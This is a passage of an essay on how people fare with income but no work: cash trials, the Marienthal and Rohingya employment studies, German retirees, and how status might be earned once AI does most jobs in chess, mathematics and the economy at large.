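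Paying everyone avoids both problems. In another Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages about 75 US cents a day, and has promised some of those villages 12 years of payments. Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and their colleagues reported in 2023 that after about two years people were working no less overall, though some had moved from wage work to their own businesses. These villagers were very poor and could use the extra money to buy stock or tools, so they are a weak guide to how people who already have a comfortable income would respond.

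### Did a guaranteed income break up marriages?

In the 1970s, the American government tested a negative income tax on families in Seattle and Denver. A negative income tax pays a family the most when it earns nothing, and less as its earnings rise. Some families received thousands of dollars a year for three or five years, some received job counselling and subsidised training, and some received both.

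In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that couples in the experiment were more likely to separate. Opponents of guaranteed incomes cited the finding for years. Surprisingly, the most generous payments did not increase break-ups the most. This may be because even a small guarantee made it easier for a wife to leave, while a large one also relieved the couple's money troubles.

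The economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker disputed the finding. In *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, they separated families who received only money from those who also got training. They used data from the whole experiment and allowed for couples who reunited or dropped out of the study. They found that money alone had no effect on marriages "of any practical or statistical significance", as they put it in a summary.

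The two sides disagreed partly about which families to count. Including those who got training makes the sample larger, which helps if training had no effect on marriage. But if training did affect marriage, for instance by helping wives find jobs, including those families would wrongly attribute that effect to the money. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* also found no reliable support for a large rise in break-ups, but it is not independent confirmation, because Cain wrote its paper on families. Hannan and Tuma defended their original conclusion in 1990.

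Cain and Wissoker's approach is better suited to judging a cash payment. The OpenResearch trial also found no effect on divorce, which gives their view some support, but only 22 per cent of its participants were married at the start, so a small effect remains possible. Swedish wives who won the lottery divorced sooner, but their prizes were much larger than these payments.

### Keeping a career in view

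The OpenResearch study paid participants $1,000 a month for three years, so a 30-year-old recipient would still have to earn a living for the next three decades. Participants knew when their last payment would arrive, and the organisers reminded them repeatedly in the final year. The gap in employment between recipients and the comparison group grew during the trial, then began to narrow. Towards the end, recipients were seven percentage points more likely to be looking for work. After the payments stopped, the employment gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

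Four decades after the Seattle and Denver experiment, Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, found that adults who had been in the paid groups earned about $1,800 a year less after it ended. Those payments fell as earnings rose, so they discouraged work more than an unconditional payment would. Even so, working less for a few years may do lasting damage to a career. That risk gives people on a temporary stipend a reason to keep their jobs, which they would not have if the payments were permanent and enough to live on. A three-year trial is also too short to measure how many children people have over their lifetimes.

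A longer trial might not change what a community expects of its members. Like lottery winners, the OpenResearch recipients lived among people who still had to work, and the researchers found only a handful of participants who knew each other. Corinth and Mayhew point out that a permanent payment to everyone would be more likely to change norms about work.

Few trials measure rank. Researchers ask recipients about stress, spending and satisfaction, but seldom ask anyone else what they think of the recipients. Caren's story is valuable because it includes her mother-in-law's opinion. Researchers could collect such opinions systematically by asking neighbours, before and after the payments, whose advice they seek, whom they would choose to represent them and whom they would want their children to marry.

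## Pensioners, the unemployed and refugees paid to work

Most people in the cash trials could keep their jobs, so the trials provide little evidence of what people lose when they stop working but still have an income. Studies of retirement, and of paid work for people who had none, provide better evidence. They help test two explanations of why people without jobs tend to be unhappy even when they have enough to live on. One is that people need work itself, because a job provides things that money can't replace. The other is that they suffer mainly because other people expect adults of working age to have a job, in which case they need only an accepted reason not to have one.

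### What a job supplies besides pay

In the early 1930s the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed during the Great Depression. The researchers called the villagers' sudden abundance of free time a "tragic gift", because many villagers wasted it and became miserable.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory that Jahoda later built on this and other research. People take jobs for the money, but a job also has five unintended benefits. It structures the day and the week, brings people into regular contact with others outside their families, and lets them contribute to a shared purpose. It gives them status, since almost any job earns more respect than unemployment. It also keeps them active, because someone else sets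 them goals.

Jahoda believed that people everywhere need these five things. Hobbies and voluntary work can provide some of them, but usually not enough, and not regularly enough, to replace a job. On this account, people struggle to organise their own time because schools and then employers have done it for them since childhood.

The Marienthal study could not prove the theory because the villagers had lost their pay along with their work, and the researchers had no similar village with an open factory for comparison. One woman who wanted to return to the factory said it was "not only for the money", so money was presumably part of her reason.

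Paul and colleagues pooled the results of later studies and found that people with jobs reported more of all five things than unemployed people. Each of the five was linked to better mental health even with the others held constant. Together with having enough money, they accounted for 19 per cent of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and depression can also make someone withdraw from friends, neglect a timetable or lose a job.

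### Paid work in a refugee camp

An experiment in Bangladesh tested the effect of work separately from the effect of pay. About 780,000 Rohingya fled mass killings in Myanmar in late 2017, and most now live in camps where they have no legal right to work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 of these refugees and randomly assigned them, in groups of neighbours, to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group did paid work, earning an average of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. Another got the same sum for answering a five-minute weekly survey. The control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

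The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Four times a day, workers walked around their part of the camp and recorded on a picture sheet what 15 of their neighbours were doing. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to plan services.

Compared with the control group, workers improved by 0.21 units on an index of standardised measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. People who got only the cash improved by 0.06 units, which was not statistically significant. Of these measures, only life satisfaction rose clearly with cash alone. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that another study found for a year of weekly counselling in the same camps. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which is hard to explain as a wish to please the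 interviewer.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, about equal to the average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most of them, or 55 per cent of all the workers, still chose the unpaid work. Some may have hoped it would lead to another job, although six weeks later former workers were no more likely than cash recipients to expect one.

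Hussam and colleagues tried to find out which part of the job helped by asking participants to compare themselves with the most valuable member of their family. Work raised people's ratings of themselves, while cash alone seemed to lower them slightly. The difference came almost entirely from men, whose ratings rose with the job and fell with cash alone. Women rated themselves higher with either the job or the cash.

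There was less evidence for the other items on Jahoda's list. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients, and the two groups gave similar accounts of how they spent the previous day. The people who had been most idle did not benefit the most. Giving some workers a calendar of all their working days in advance also made no difference. This is a weak test of whether people need a timetable, because workers without the calendar still had a timetable.

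The results for men suggest the influence of a social norm. Rohingya men traditionally support their families, so a wage let them do what others expected of them, and a handout may have reminded them that they couldn't. But a worker who cared only about providing for a family should have taken the 200 taka. Workers' wellbeing was also about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each day that had passed since they last worked, so doing the work seems to have mattered as well as having the job.

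A camp is a poor model of a rich society. The refugees get food rations whether or not they work, as they would with an unconditional livelihood, but the rations don't cover their basic needs, and there is very little to do. A typical man in the study spent two and a half hours a day completely idle. People said they would rather go for walks, nap, read prayer books, see friends or spend time with their children than sit idle. A German pensioner can do all of these things and also join a choir, take a language course or visit Italy, so work probably adds less to a pensioner's life. Distraction may also be unusually valuable to people who have fled a massacre, and there were hints that the job helped most with depression among those who had lost someone close to them.

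The job was also relatively pleasant, with short hours and a kind employer. If seven and a half hours of work a week can do this much good, people may need something useful to do, but nothing close to a full-time job.

### From unemployed to retired

When long-term unemployed people reach pension age, their days hardly change, because they were already without a job. If the lack of work itself makes them unhappy, retiring should not make them feel better. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, tested this with a survey that questioned the same Germans every year from 1984 to 2009. They followed 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring and about 2,100 who had retired from a job.

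People who retired from a job rated their satisfaction with life at 7.2 out of 10 both before and after. Among the long-term unemployed, the average rose from 6.1 to 6.5 in the year they retired and then stayed about the same. A VoxEU article by the same researchers compares this increase with the effect of marriage, which raises satisfaction by about 0.2 points.

Hetschko and colleagues explain the rise with a theory of identity by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. People gain satisfaction, *I*, from living up to what others expect of their social group. Adults of working age should have a job, so

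I(working age, employed) > I(working age, not employed).

Nobody expects pensioners to have one, so

I(retired, not employed) = I(working age, employed).

Workers who retire should feel no different, because they met expectations before retiring and still do. Unemployed people break the expectation to work until they retire, when their age exempts them from it even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

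Retirement might help the unemployed in other ways. Their household incomes rose by 6 per cent, or about 75 euros a month, but the gain from retiring remained when the researchers held income constant. Retirement also freed them from applying for jobs. People who had been looking for work gained about 0.4 points more than those who hadn't, though this estimate is imprecise. Relief from job search can't be the whole explanation, because men gained about 0.4 points even with job search held constant. For most of the period, German rules also let unemployed people aged 58 and over draw benefits without accepting job offers, so many of them were already free of that pressure. The study could not rule out that retirement helped because a pension feels more secure than unemployment benefit.

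The gain probably has little to do with people retiring because their lives were already improving, since many of the unemployed had to take their pension as soon as they qualified. In a poster on the study, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was even larger among people who were forced to retire.

Women with no earlier spells of unemployment gained almost nothing, perhaps because people of that generation expected mainly men to have jobs. The same explanation would also fit the Rohingya men. However, German women with earlier spells of unemployment did gain, so sex alone does not explain the difference.

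The norm does not explain the whole gap between the two groups. Before retirement, the unemployed were about 1.05 points less satisfied than workers of a similar age, and afterwards they were still about 0.7 points less satisfied. They were also poorer, less educated and less healthy, which could explain the remaining gap. According to VoxEU, after adjusting for such differences, their satisfaction returned to what it was before they lost their jobs.

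In an earlier study cited by Hetschko and colleagues, Knabe and others looked at how unemployed Germans felt during the day. They were sadder than employed people while doing similar things, but over a whole day they felt about as good, because they spent the time on more pleasant activities than work. They were much less satisfied only when they judged their lives as a whole. Lottery winners similarly show large gains in satisfaction but no clear gain in happiness. The German results fit the norm explanation better than Jahoda's, since a lack of company or activity should make people feel worse during the day.

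### What pensioners lose and what they keep

People who retire from a job lose their timetable, colleagues and work goals all at once. *Continuity in Well-Being in the Transition to Retirement*, a review, notes that researchers long regarded this as a crisis for older workers. The German data show no such crisis on average, but individuals varied widely. About 31 per cent of those who retired from jobs became more satisfied with their lives, and 31 per cent became less satisfied. On average, they also became slightly more satisfied with their health, which may mean only that a bad back matters less once they no longer have to do physical work. The study left out people who still wanted to return to work, who may have been the unhappiest.

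Retirement even seems to give some people a stronger sense of purpose. Earlier research found that retired people felt less purpose than workers, but people who feel aimless or ill may retire sooner. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) avoided this problem in a study of 8,113 Americans by using the incentives in Social Security, the public pension system. These make people more likely to retire at certain ages and don't depend on how purposeful a person feels. Retirement caused a sizeable increase in purpose, mainly among people of lower socioeconomic status who had left jobs they disliked. The shared purpose in Jahoda's theory may be easier to find in some jobs than in others.

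Even so, pensioners do lack much of what Jahoda thought people needed. Paul and colleagues found them almost as short of the five things as the unemployed, though not as short of money. *The need for work* (2010), a survey of 998 Germans, found that people outside the labour force (pensioners, students and homemakers) had less structure, contact, purpose and activity than people with jobs, including unskilled manual workers. But only the unemployed reported less status than people with jobs.

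If pensioners are short of four of the five things and still as satisfied as when they were working, the fifth may matter most. This inference is shaky because the survey did not report pensioners separately, and it measured how much people felt valued by others, which may differ from how much others valued them. But it fits the German pension-age results, in which people became more satisfied just when they joined a group with an accepted place in society.

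Pensioners may owe their status to their past work. Hetschko and colleagues tested part of this idea and found that unemployment just before retirement did not make people less satisfied afterwards. But most of these people had worked for many years. Germans needed at least 15 years in the public pension system to draw an early pension on grounds of unemployment. Pensioners can therefore tell themselves and others that they have earned their rest. Someone who had received a stipend since the age of 18 could not say this, although peers and bannermen gave other reasons why they deserved theirs.

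### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, the public employment service ran a different experiment in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, it offered a job to everyone there who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then took jobs with private employers, supported by a wage subsidy, but most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, sewing, gardening and renovation. One participant, Werner V., aged 60, had made more than 600 job applications in three years, and went on to document the history of Marienthal.

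Nobody had to take a job, but everyone offered one after the training accepted it. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) matched the first 62 participants in pairs of similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared people who could already have started work with those still waiting. The table shows the gains on scales from 0 to 1. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the programme had no effect.

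| | Gain from starting early | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | +0.20 | 0.003 |
| Recognition from friends | +0.14 | 0.03 |
| Activity | +0.11 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | +0.09 | 0.12 |
| Shared purpose | +0.06 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | +0.05 | 0.17 |
| Social status | −0.01 | 0.61 |

Kasy and Lehner conclude that the jobs improved all five things on Jahoda's list. The results point that way, but only 43 people answered these questions, so the improvements in contact, purpose and time structure could easily be due to chance. General wellbeing also improved, while anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

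The jobs also raised participants' incomes from about 890 to 1,280 euros a month, and no group received the extra money without the work. Kasy and Lehner doubt that 390 euros could explain such large effects, but the biggest gain in the table is in freedom from financial strain. The Rohingya experiment is much better evidence for separating the effects of work from those of money.

Starting work made no difference to social status, but both groups in Marienthal scored about 0.60, compared with 0.50 among similar unemployed people in other towns. Even people who had only just begun their training, with a job to follow, felt that they stood higher. This is partly because the questions asked whether people's status had recently changed and whether they expected it to rise, as well as where they stood on a ladder of money, education and respected jobs. Still, work they had not yet done can't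 have raised their status. The promise of a job may have been enough to stop them feeling unwanted. The comparison is rough, however, because only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns answered the survey.

### If nobody is expected to work

A sum can combine the two explanations. Let J be what a job supplies besides pay, F the value of the free time it uses up, and N the harm a person suffers from breaking the norm. If income stays the same, each change of circumstances should affect wellbeing as follows.

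| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A German retires from a job | F − J | About 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| A German retires from long-term unemployment | N | +0.35 on the same scale |
| A refugee gets work instead of the same money | J + N − F | +0.15 on the index |
| Nobody is expected to work, and a worker stops | F − J | Unknown |

If people need work itself, J is much larger than F, and most people would still be worse off without jobs after the norm ended. If the norm causes most of the harm, F is about as large as J or larger, and people without jobs would feel much as pensioners do now once the norm ended.

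The German results favour the norm, at least for people of about 60. A job may still supply more than pay, since workers who retire may lose something valuable but gain free time worth just as much. The Rohingya result can't separate J from N, but it is easy to reconcile with the German one. The refugees already had far more free time than they could use, so they lost little by giving up a few hours of it, and even a modest J would have made the job worth having. Their willingness to work unpaid is the best evidence that J is not zero.

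Other research has looked at places where the norm is weaker. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa in which the gap in wellbeing between people with and without jobs was smaller where unemployment was higher. This may be because unemployed people with many unemployed neighbours feel less of a failure, but the gap would also shrink if high unemployment made workers afraid of losing their jobs. Another study measured the norm by how many people in a region had voted to cut unemployment benefits. Where fewer had, the unemployed were closer to everyone else in satisfaction. Both results, like the "community effect" in Dauphin, suggest that N would shrink as fewer people worked.

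The effect of stopping work would probably differ a good deal between people. The American results on sense of purpose suggest that people who dislike their jobs would gain, and those with absorbing jobs might lose. Age could matter even more. A 60-year-old may be tired, and has had decades to make friends, raise a family and learn how to use free time. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would have to do these things without one, and studies of pensioners can't show how well that would go.

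Students are a better guide to the young. Nobody expects them to have a full-time job, and a university gives them a timetable, company and goals set by others. Paul and colleagues found that students had somewhat less of the things on Jahoda's list than employed people did, but were closer to them than to unemployed people. An institution can therefore supply most of these things without paying people a wage, although most students are also studying to get a job.

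## What would differ if AI did the work

Nearly everyone in the earlier cases lived alongside people who still had to work, and most lived on what those people produced. No society has handed nearly all its paid work to AI, so nobody can observe what would determine status there. Some writers expect status to depend on owning capital. Others expect people to compete for each other's time, which machines can't make more of, or to earn respect through games, art, care and local life. The last prediction can already be partly tested in chess and much of mathematics, where AI now outperforms people.

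### Owning the machines

Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about the project than the salary. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the computers could run many copies of the best system. The rich could then turn wealth into results more reliably, and people with only their labour to sell would lose their usual way of overtaking them.

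On this argument, money would matter more after AGI than before it, even if nobody went hungry. A family's rank would depend on how much capital it owned when AI took over the work. Those who owned little would form what many people in the AI industry call a "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun describing the fear that people have only a short time left to build wealth before everyone's class position freezes. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect this, and City Journal agrees.

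Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives one reason for doubt. Income from capital could dwarf wages in two ways. Human labour could become worthless, or capital could keep accumulating until wages were trivial beside it. The second way requires

r > d + s

at every level of capital, for ever. Here r is the yearly return on capital, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and s is the return savers need before they will put off spending. Suppose d is 5 per cent and s is 3 per cent, so people add capital only while it returns more than 8 per cent. If it returns 12 per cent now and each doubling of the stock lowers the return by one point, they will stop after four doublings. Returns might fall like this because machines need land, for example.

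The objection is strong if people still have useful work to do. It is weaker in the case of AGI, which could make most labour nearly worthless even without endless accumulation.

Owners might also lose their capital. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* compares these owners with French nobles, whose property revolutionaries took by force. It warns that some owners could lose their capital without violence, if others made laws and finance too complicated for them to defend it. A reader commenting on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* expects people to lose control even if AI takes over peacefully and gradually. These are speculations, but they are a reason to doubt that a share portfolio bought today would secure a family's rank for centuries.

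Even secure ownership of capital would not settle most people's rank. If 5 per cent of people owned all the machines and everyone else lived on the same payment, ownership would separate the two groups and rank the owners among themselves, but it could not rank the other 95 per cent against each other. They would need another basis for rank, as ordinary Qataris do when nearly all of them can get a junior government post.

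Inherited rank might become more stable among the owners. In Cole and colleagues' model, the aristocratic marriage rule fails if a low-ranking family becomes rich enough to tempt a high-ranking bride. Without careers or new businesses, few families could become that rich.

### Competing for other people's time

If a machine could make any shoe for free, shoes would stop being status markers, because everyone could have the finest pair. People who still wanted to display their rank would turn to whatever stayed scarce. Human time would stay scarce because better machines can't add hours to the day. If people therefore preferred things that a person had made or performed, conspicuous consumption could keep many people in paid work even though machines could do everything more cheaply. Workers would have a reason to take these jobs, because their pay would let them buy other people's time.

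Handmade furniture and clothes already cost more than machine-made ones that work just as well. Some shirtmakers embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt so that it looks handmade. If a machine could copy handmade work perfectly, buyers would need some other proof that a person had made it. A live performance or a personal service might be easier to verify.

Human time is a positional good in an unusually strict sense. If the 1,000 adults in a town each sell ten hours a week, the average resident can buy only ten hours. A resident who buys 400 hours takes all the hours that 40 people sell. A larger dividend for everyone would raise the price of an hour, but would add hours only if people chose to work longer.

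Scarcity may not be the only reason people value human-made things. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human-made print fell a lot, but the value of the AI-made print did not fall. Imas thinks buyers of the single human-made print felt a connection with the artist. Rank might also explain the result, if a unique picture is worth showing off only when a person made it.

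Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that spending on human work will remain a large share of the economy. In the same interview, he and Patel imagine a Mongolian economist in 1400 who foresees machines supplying plenty of yurts, yogurt and transport. The economist might expect people to spend nearly all their money on singers, but machines also gave people countless new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects AI to have the same effect, though he says it could go either way.

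Both sides could be partly right, because human work could be a small part of the economy and still pay well, at least for the people customers want to hire. Suppose a household's income rises from $60,000 to $600,000 and its spending on human services rises from $6,000 to $30,000. That spending falls from 10 to 5 per cent of its income, but the people it hires receive five times as much.

These jobs might not give status to the people who do them. A Victorian footman displayed his employer's rank, but few people envied him. A famous singer and a waiter both sell human time, but audiences admire the singer, while the waiter may be there to make the diners feel important. Emiratis objected to an advertisement for jobs at Subway because they associated the work with lower-ranking foreigners. If customers pay mainly for the feeling of having a person serve them, automation could bring back a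 class of servants.

### Unpaid roles

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson finds a precedent in twentieth-century homes. Law and custom kept many women out of paid work, but these women built respected lives around children, relatives, neighbours and churches. Then washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the work they were expert at.

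At first, household machines didn't free up time, because families came to expect whiter laundry, tidier rooms and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together did by the early 2010s. Many felt that the effort no longer had much point. In 1963, the writer Betty Friedan called this complaint "the problem that has no name". Many women later found a purpose in careers, although the feminist Germaine Greer warned against measuring a woman's worth by her paid work, as it had been measured by perfect housekeeping.

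Stevenson argues that money alone will not solve this problem after AGI. Richer people and countries are more satisfied with life, but in a study of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for religion. In Japan, a sense of *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, is more closely linked to volunteering and community life than to income. Stevenson therefore wants societies to give more recognition to parents, carers, mentors, volunteers, artists and good neighbours.

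These are correlations, and people who already have a sense of purpose may be readier to volunteer. The housewife is also an imperfect precedent, because her family needed much of her work and her household usually lived on a wage that somebody earned. But like pensioners, she had an accepted reason not to have a job, and this may have mattered as much as her work. The history of housework also suggests that unpaid roles can become competitive. Parents with nothing else to do might try to outdo each other at raising children, which would exhaust both them and the children.

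A government could pay carers or give them medals, but it couldn't make their neighbours admire them. Local standing would have to come from what people see each other do. It may be easier to earn when everyone is at home during the day, and harder if AI gives better advice than a trusted neighbour and better lessons than a volunteer coach.

### Chess after the machines won

The philosophers John Danaher and Nick Bostrom have suggested that games could give people worthwhile goals when nobody needs their labour. Chess is the obvious test case, because a computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997 and a phone can now beat any human player.

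People have not lost interest in chess, even though machines play it better than they do. Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, reports that Chess.com grew from 35 million accounts in June 2020 to more than 277 million members in November 2026, and that its users played almost 2.8 billion games in three months. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* explain much of the growth, and many of the accounts are probably inactive.

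The former world champion Viswanathan Anand told Averre that even casual fans want to know who the best player is. They mean the best human player. In December 2026 the defending champion, Gukesh D, was two points behind Javokhir Sindarov before the ninth game of their title match. Both soon ran very short of time and made mistakes, and Gukesh was close to losing until Sindarov blundered on move 32, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026). A computer would have played better, but without the same suspense.

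Chess may also raise a player's standing outside the game. ChessBase's *Chess on a CV wins 13 to 1 with senior managers* (2026) reports a British survey of 2,204 adults. Among senior managers and professionals, 52.8 per cent said that chess on a CV would make them more likely to hire one of two equally qualified candidates, and 4.1 per cent said less likely. World Chess, which promotes the game, commissioned the survey, and respondents did not have to act on their answers. The managers presumably treat chess as a sign of abilities useful at work. If employers no longer needed those abilities, chess players would have to rely for their standing on people who admire the game for its own sake.

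### Mathematicians after the proofs

Mathematicians have had far less time to adjust. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer's view that mathematics was "quite safe" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry. By September, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the most famous in mathematics.

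*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Almost all answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further results on 6 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

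The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents also feared for their jobs and funding, and an unconditional livelihood would partly ease those fears. But their written answers show that they had lost more than security. One worried that AI had "cheapened" papers that had taken countless hours. Another had published proofs that AI discovered and was "not proud of them", though they looked good on a CV. A third felt insulted when professors asked for help checking AI-written proofs, because the request turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

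Others were less troubled. One respondent had never cared much about advancing the field themselves and simply wanted to know the answers. Another was relieved that publishing might count for less, and hoped this would end the pressure to produce papers and make people value teaching more. Someone who loves understanding mathematics can keep much of that pleasure when AI finds the proof, but being the first to solve a problem is a positional good, and AI is leaving fewer problems for people to solve first.

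One difference between chess and mathematics is that a chess result is still good evidence of a player's ability, because the rules forbid help from a computer and opponents and officials watch for cheating. A mathematical paper used to be similar evidence, because only a capable mathematician could write one. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, points out that universities used publications as a proxy for ability. Baker also finds journal editors moving towards judging the mathematics itself, however much AI contributed. If they do, someone other than the journals will have to assess the human author's ability.

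One survey respondent asked how future hiring committees would recognise a clever candidate if AI could reproduce the candidate's papers. The respondent noted that senior professors had proved their expertise before AI. Like pensioners, they keep some status from past work, but newcomers have no past work to rely on and may never get the chance to do any.

Chess players also produce nothing that people want apart from the game, whereas engineers and other mathematicians can use a theorem regardless of who proved it. A mathematician who offers society a proof may now feel much like the poor man in a story that Baker retells, which a colleague remembered from the poet Rumi. The man carries a jug of rainwater across the desert as a gift for the caliph. The caliph fills the jug with gold, then has his servants show the man the river Tigris on the way out.

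Baker nonetheless expects people to go on doing mathematics for the same reason that they still play chess. That seems likely, but mathematicians may have to change how they compete for respect. They could hold more contests without computers, or judge each other on how well they explain their work live. One respondent proposed that journals reject any paper whose author can't supply a video lecture explaining it. Achievement will probably bring prestige most reliably where an audience can see that a person did the work and would enjoy it less if a machine had done it. Sport and live music easily meet both conditions, but much office work does not, and some scientific research may not either.

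### Kuwait with robots

In an essay for ICWA, Barnard treats Kuwait's migrants as "the human equivalent of robots", which is the weakest part of the comparison. Three migrants work for every Kuwaiti, and they give even a junior official somebody to outrank. A robot can clean the house, but its owner gains little by ranking above it, since everybody else does too. In an AI-run society, the people at the bottom might be those who own no capital or have no claim on the payments.

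Barnard's worries about lost skills apply better to AI. According to the essay, hundreds of Kuwaitis who win scholarships to study abroad come home within a year because they can't do the work. In 2023 the authorities punished four education ministry employees for selling exam answers to at least 400 students. A child whose robot does the homework might learn as little as one whose foreign tutor does it. But Kuwaiti schools may have other problems, and an AI tutor that didn't give answers might be better than the schools most children attend now.

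The payments differ as well. Kuwait is better evidence about guaranteed jobs, with their own titles and promotions, than about unconditional payments. Barnard quotes a line from The Spoke's *Downsides to Universal Basic Income?*, which compares Kuwait to an automated society with a universal basic income, but the same article describes a system of government jobs in which promotion depends on seniority. The Jordan Times' *The case for an Arabian universal basic income* (2020) reports that about two-thirds of employed citizens in the Gulf monarchies work for the state.

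Kuwaitis can also leave. The film producer Fahed Al-Habib did, and he told one of Barnard's students that anyone who wanted to amount to something should do the same. Barnard observes that nobody would have this option in a world without work. Most people in the other cases also had it, and even the bannermen could pull rickshaws when their stipends stopped. If AI took nearly all the jobs, people who lost their payments might have nothing to fall back on, and those who disliked their position could not escape it through work.

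On the other hand, everyone would lose their jobs at roughly the same time. This should weaken the expectation that adults ought to work, which seems to cause much of the unhappiness of the unemployed. People whose friends were also out of work would feel less need to explain why they had no job. But the change would probably be uneven, and the first people to lose their jobs could spend years among neighbours who still had theirs. Young mathematicians may be in roughly this position now.

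AI might make a country rich enough to support everyone easily, but its government may still choose not to pay everyone. The World Economic Forum (2019) argued that automation could produce most goods and services and so strengthen the Arab states' habit of distributing surplus wealth, which population growth and falling revenue from natural resources had threatened. Kuwait may be most instructive about who controls that money. It has revoked people's citizenship, and in Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, Barnard suggests that any state promising lifelong security may come under pressure to decide who fully belongs.

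*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) explains why support for people without earned income might stop. Industrial states needed skilled workers, and workers who lived close together and could read found it easier to organise strikes for political rights, but people whose labour nobody needs can't strike. The best reply, also given in the paper, is that every developed country already supports large groups whose labour it does not value much, especially the elderly. But pensioners can vote, and working people hope to become pensioners themselves. It is uncertain whether such support would survive if everybody except the owners of AI needed it.

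### Who would get the dividend

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for sharing the income from AI by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. The table's last column lists how each proposal might affect rank, based on the earlier cases.

| Proposal | What people would get | Their control over the capital | Possible effect on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Only through voting | Recipients keep their order, far below the owners |
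| Universal basic services | Free housing, food and other services | Only through voting | Officials who allocate the best homes gain influence |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the state owns | Through the state as shareholder | People who run the fund, or know those who do, gain influence |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | Direct, as shareholders | Inequality grows if people can sell |
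| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can direct, shut down or destroy | Direct and physical | Some people gain rank through fear |

Trammell and Ho include the kill switches mainly to show how far control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks. With such a switch, people could stop production as strikers do now. Someone who could switch off the local power station would also have a lot of what psychologists call dominance, without any prestige.

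None of these schemes, as Trammell and Ho define them, requires work or service in return. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the gains from AI, according to Fast Company Middle East. Eligibility would depend on citizenship, though citizens' stakes would not necessarily be equal.

Equal payments, like Alaska's, do the least to rank recipients. A rule that paid more to long-standing residents, like the one the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in 1982, would make the size of a payment a sign of rank.

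Equality may not last if people receive assets instead of income. Suppose Anna and Ben each get shares that pay $20,000 a year, and Ben sells his to Anna to buy a boat. Anna now gets $40,000 a year from shares, and Ben gets nothing. If their children inherit what is left, Anna's family may stay richer than Ben's for generations, because Ben's descendants would have no jobs to help them catch up. Governments could forbid such sales, though bannermen in Shuangcheng found ways around a similar ban.

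Requiring service would give people a timetable, company and an answer to anyone who asked what they had done to deserve the money. People would also compete for the better posts. Useful work, such as visiting lonely people who preferred a human visitor, might earn real respect. If everyone knew machines could do the work better, the posts might become like Kuwait's emptier government jobs, with status depending on seniority and connections. The officials who decided what counted as service would gain a lot of power.

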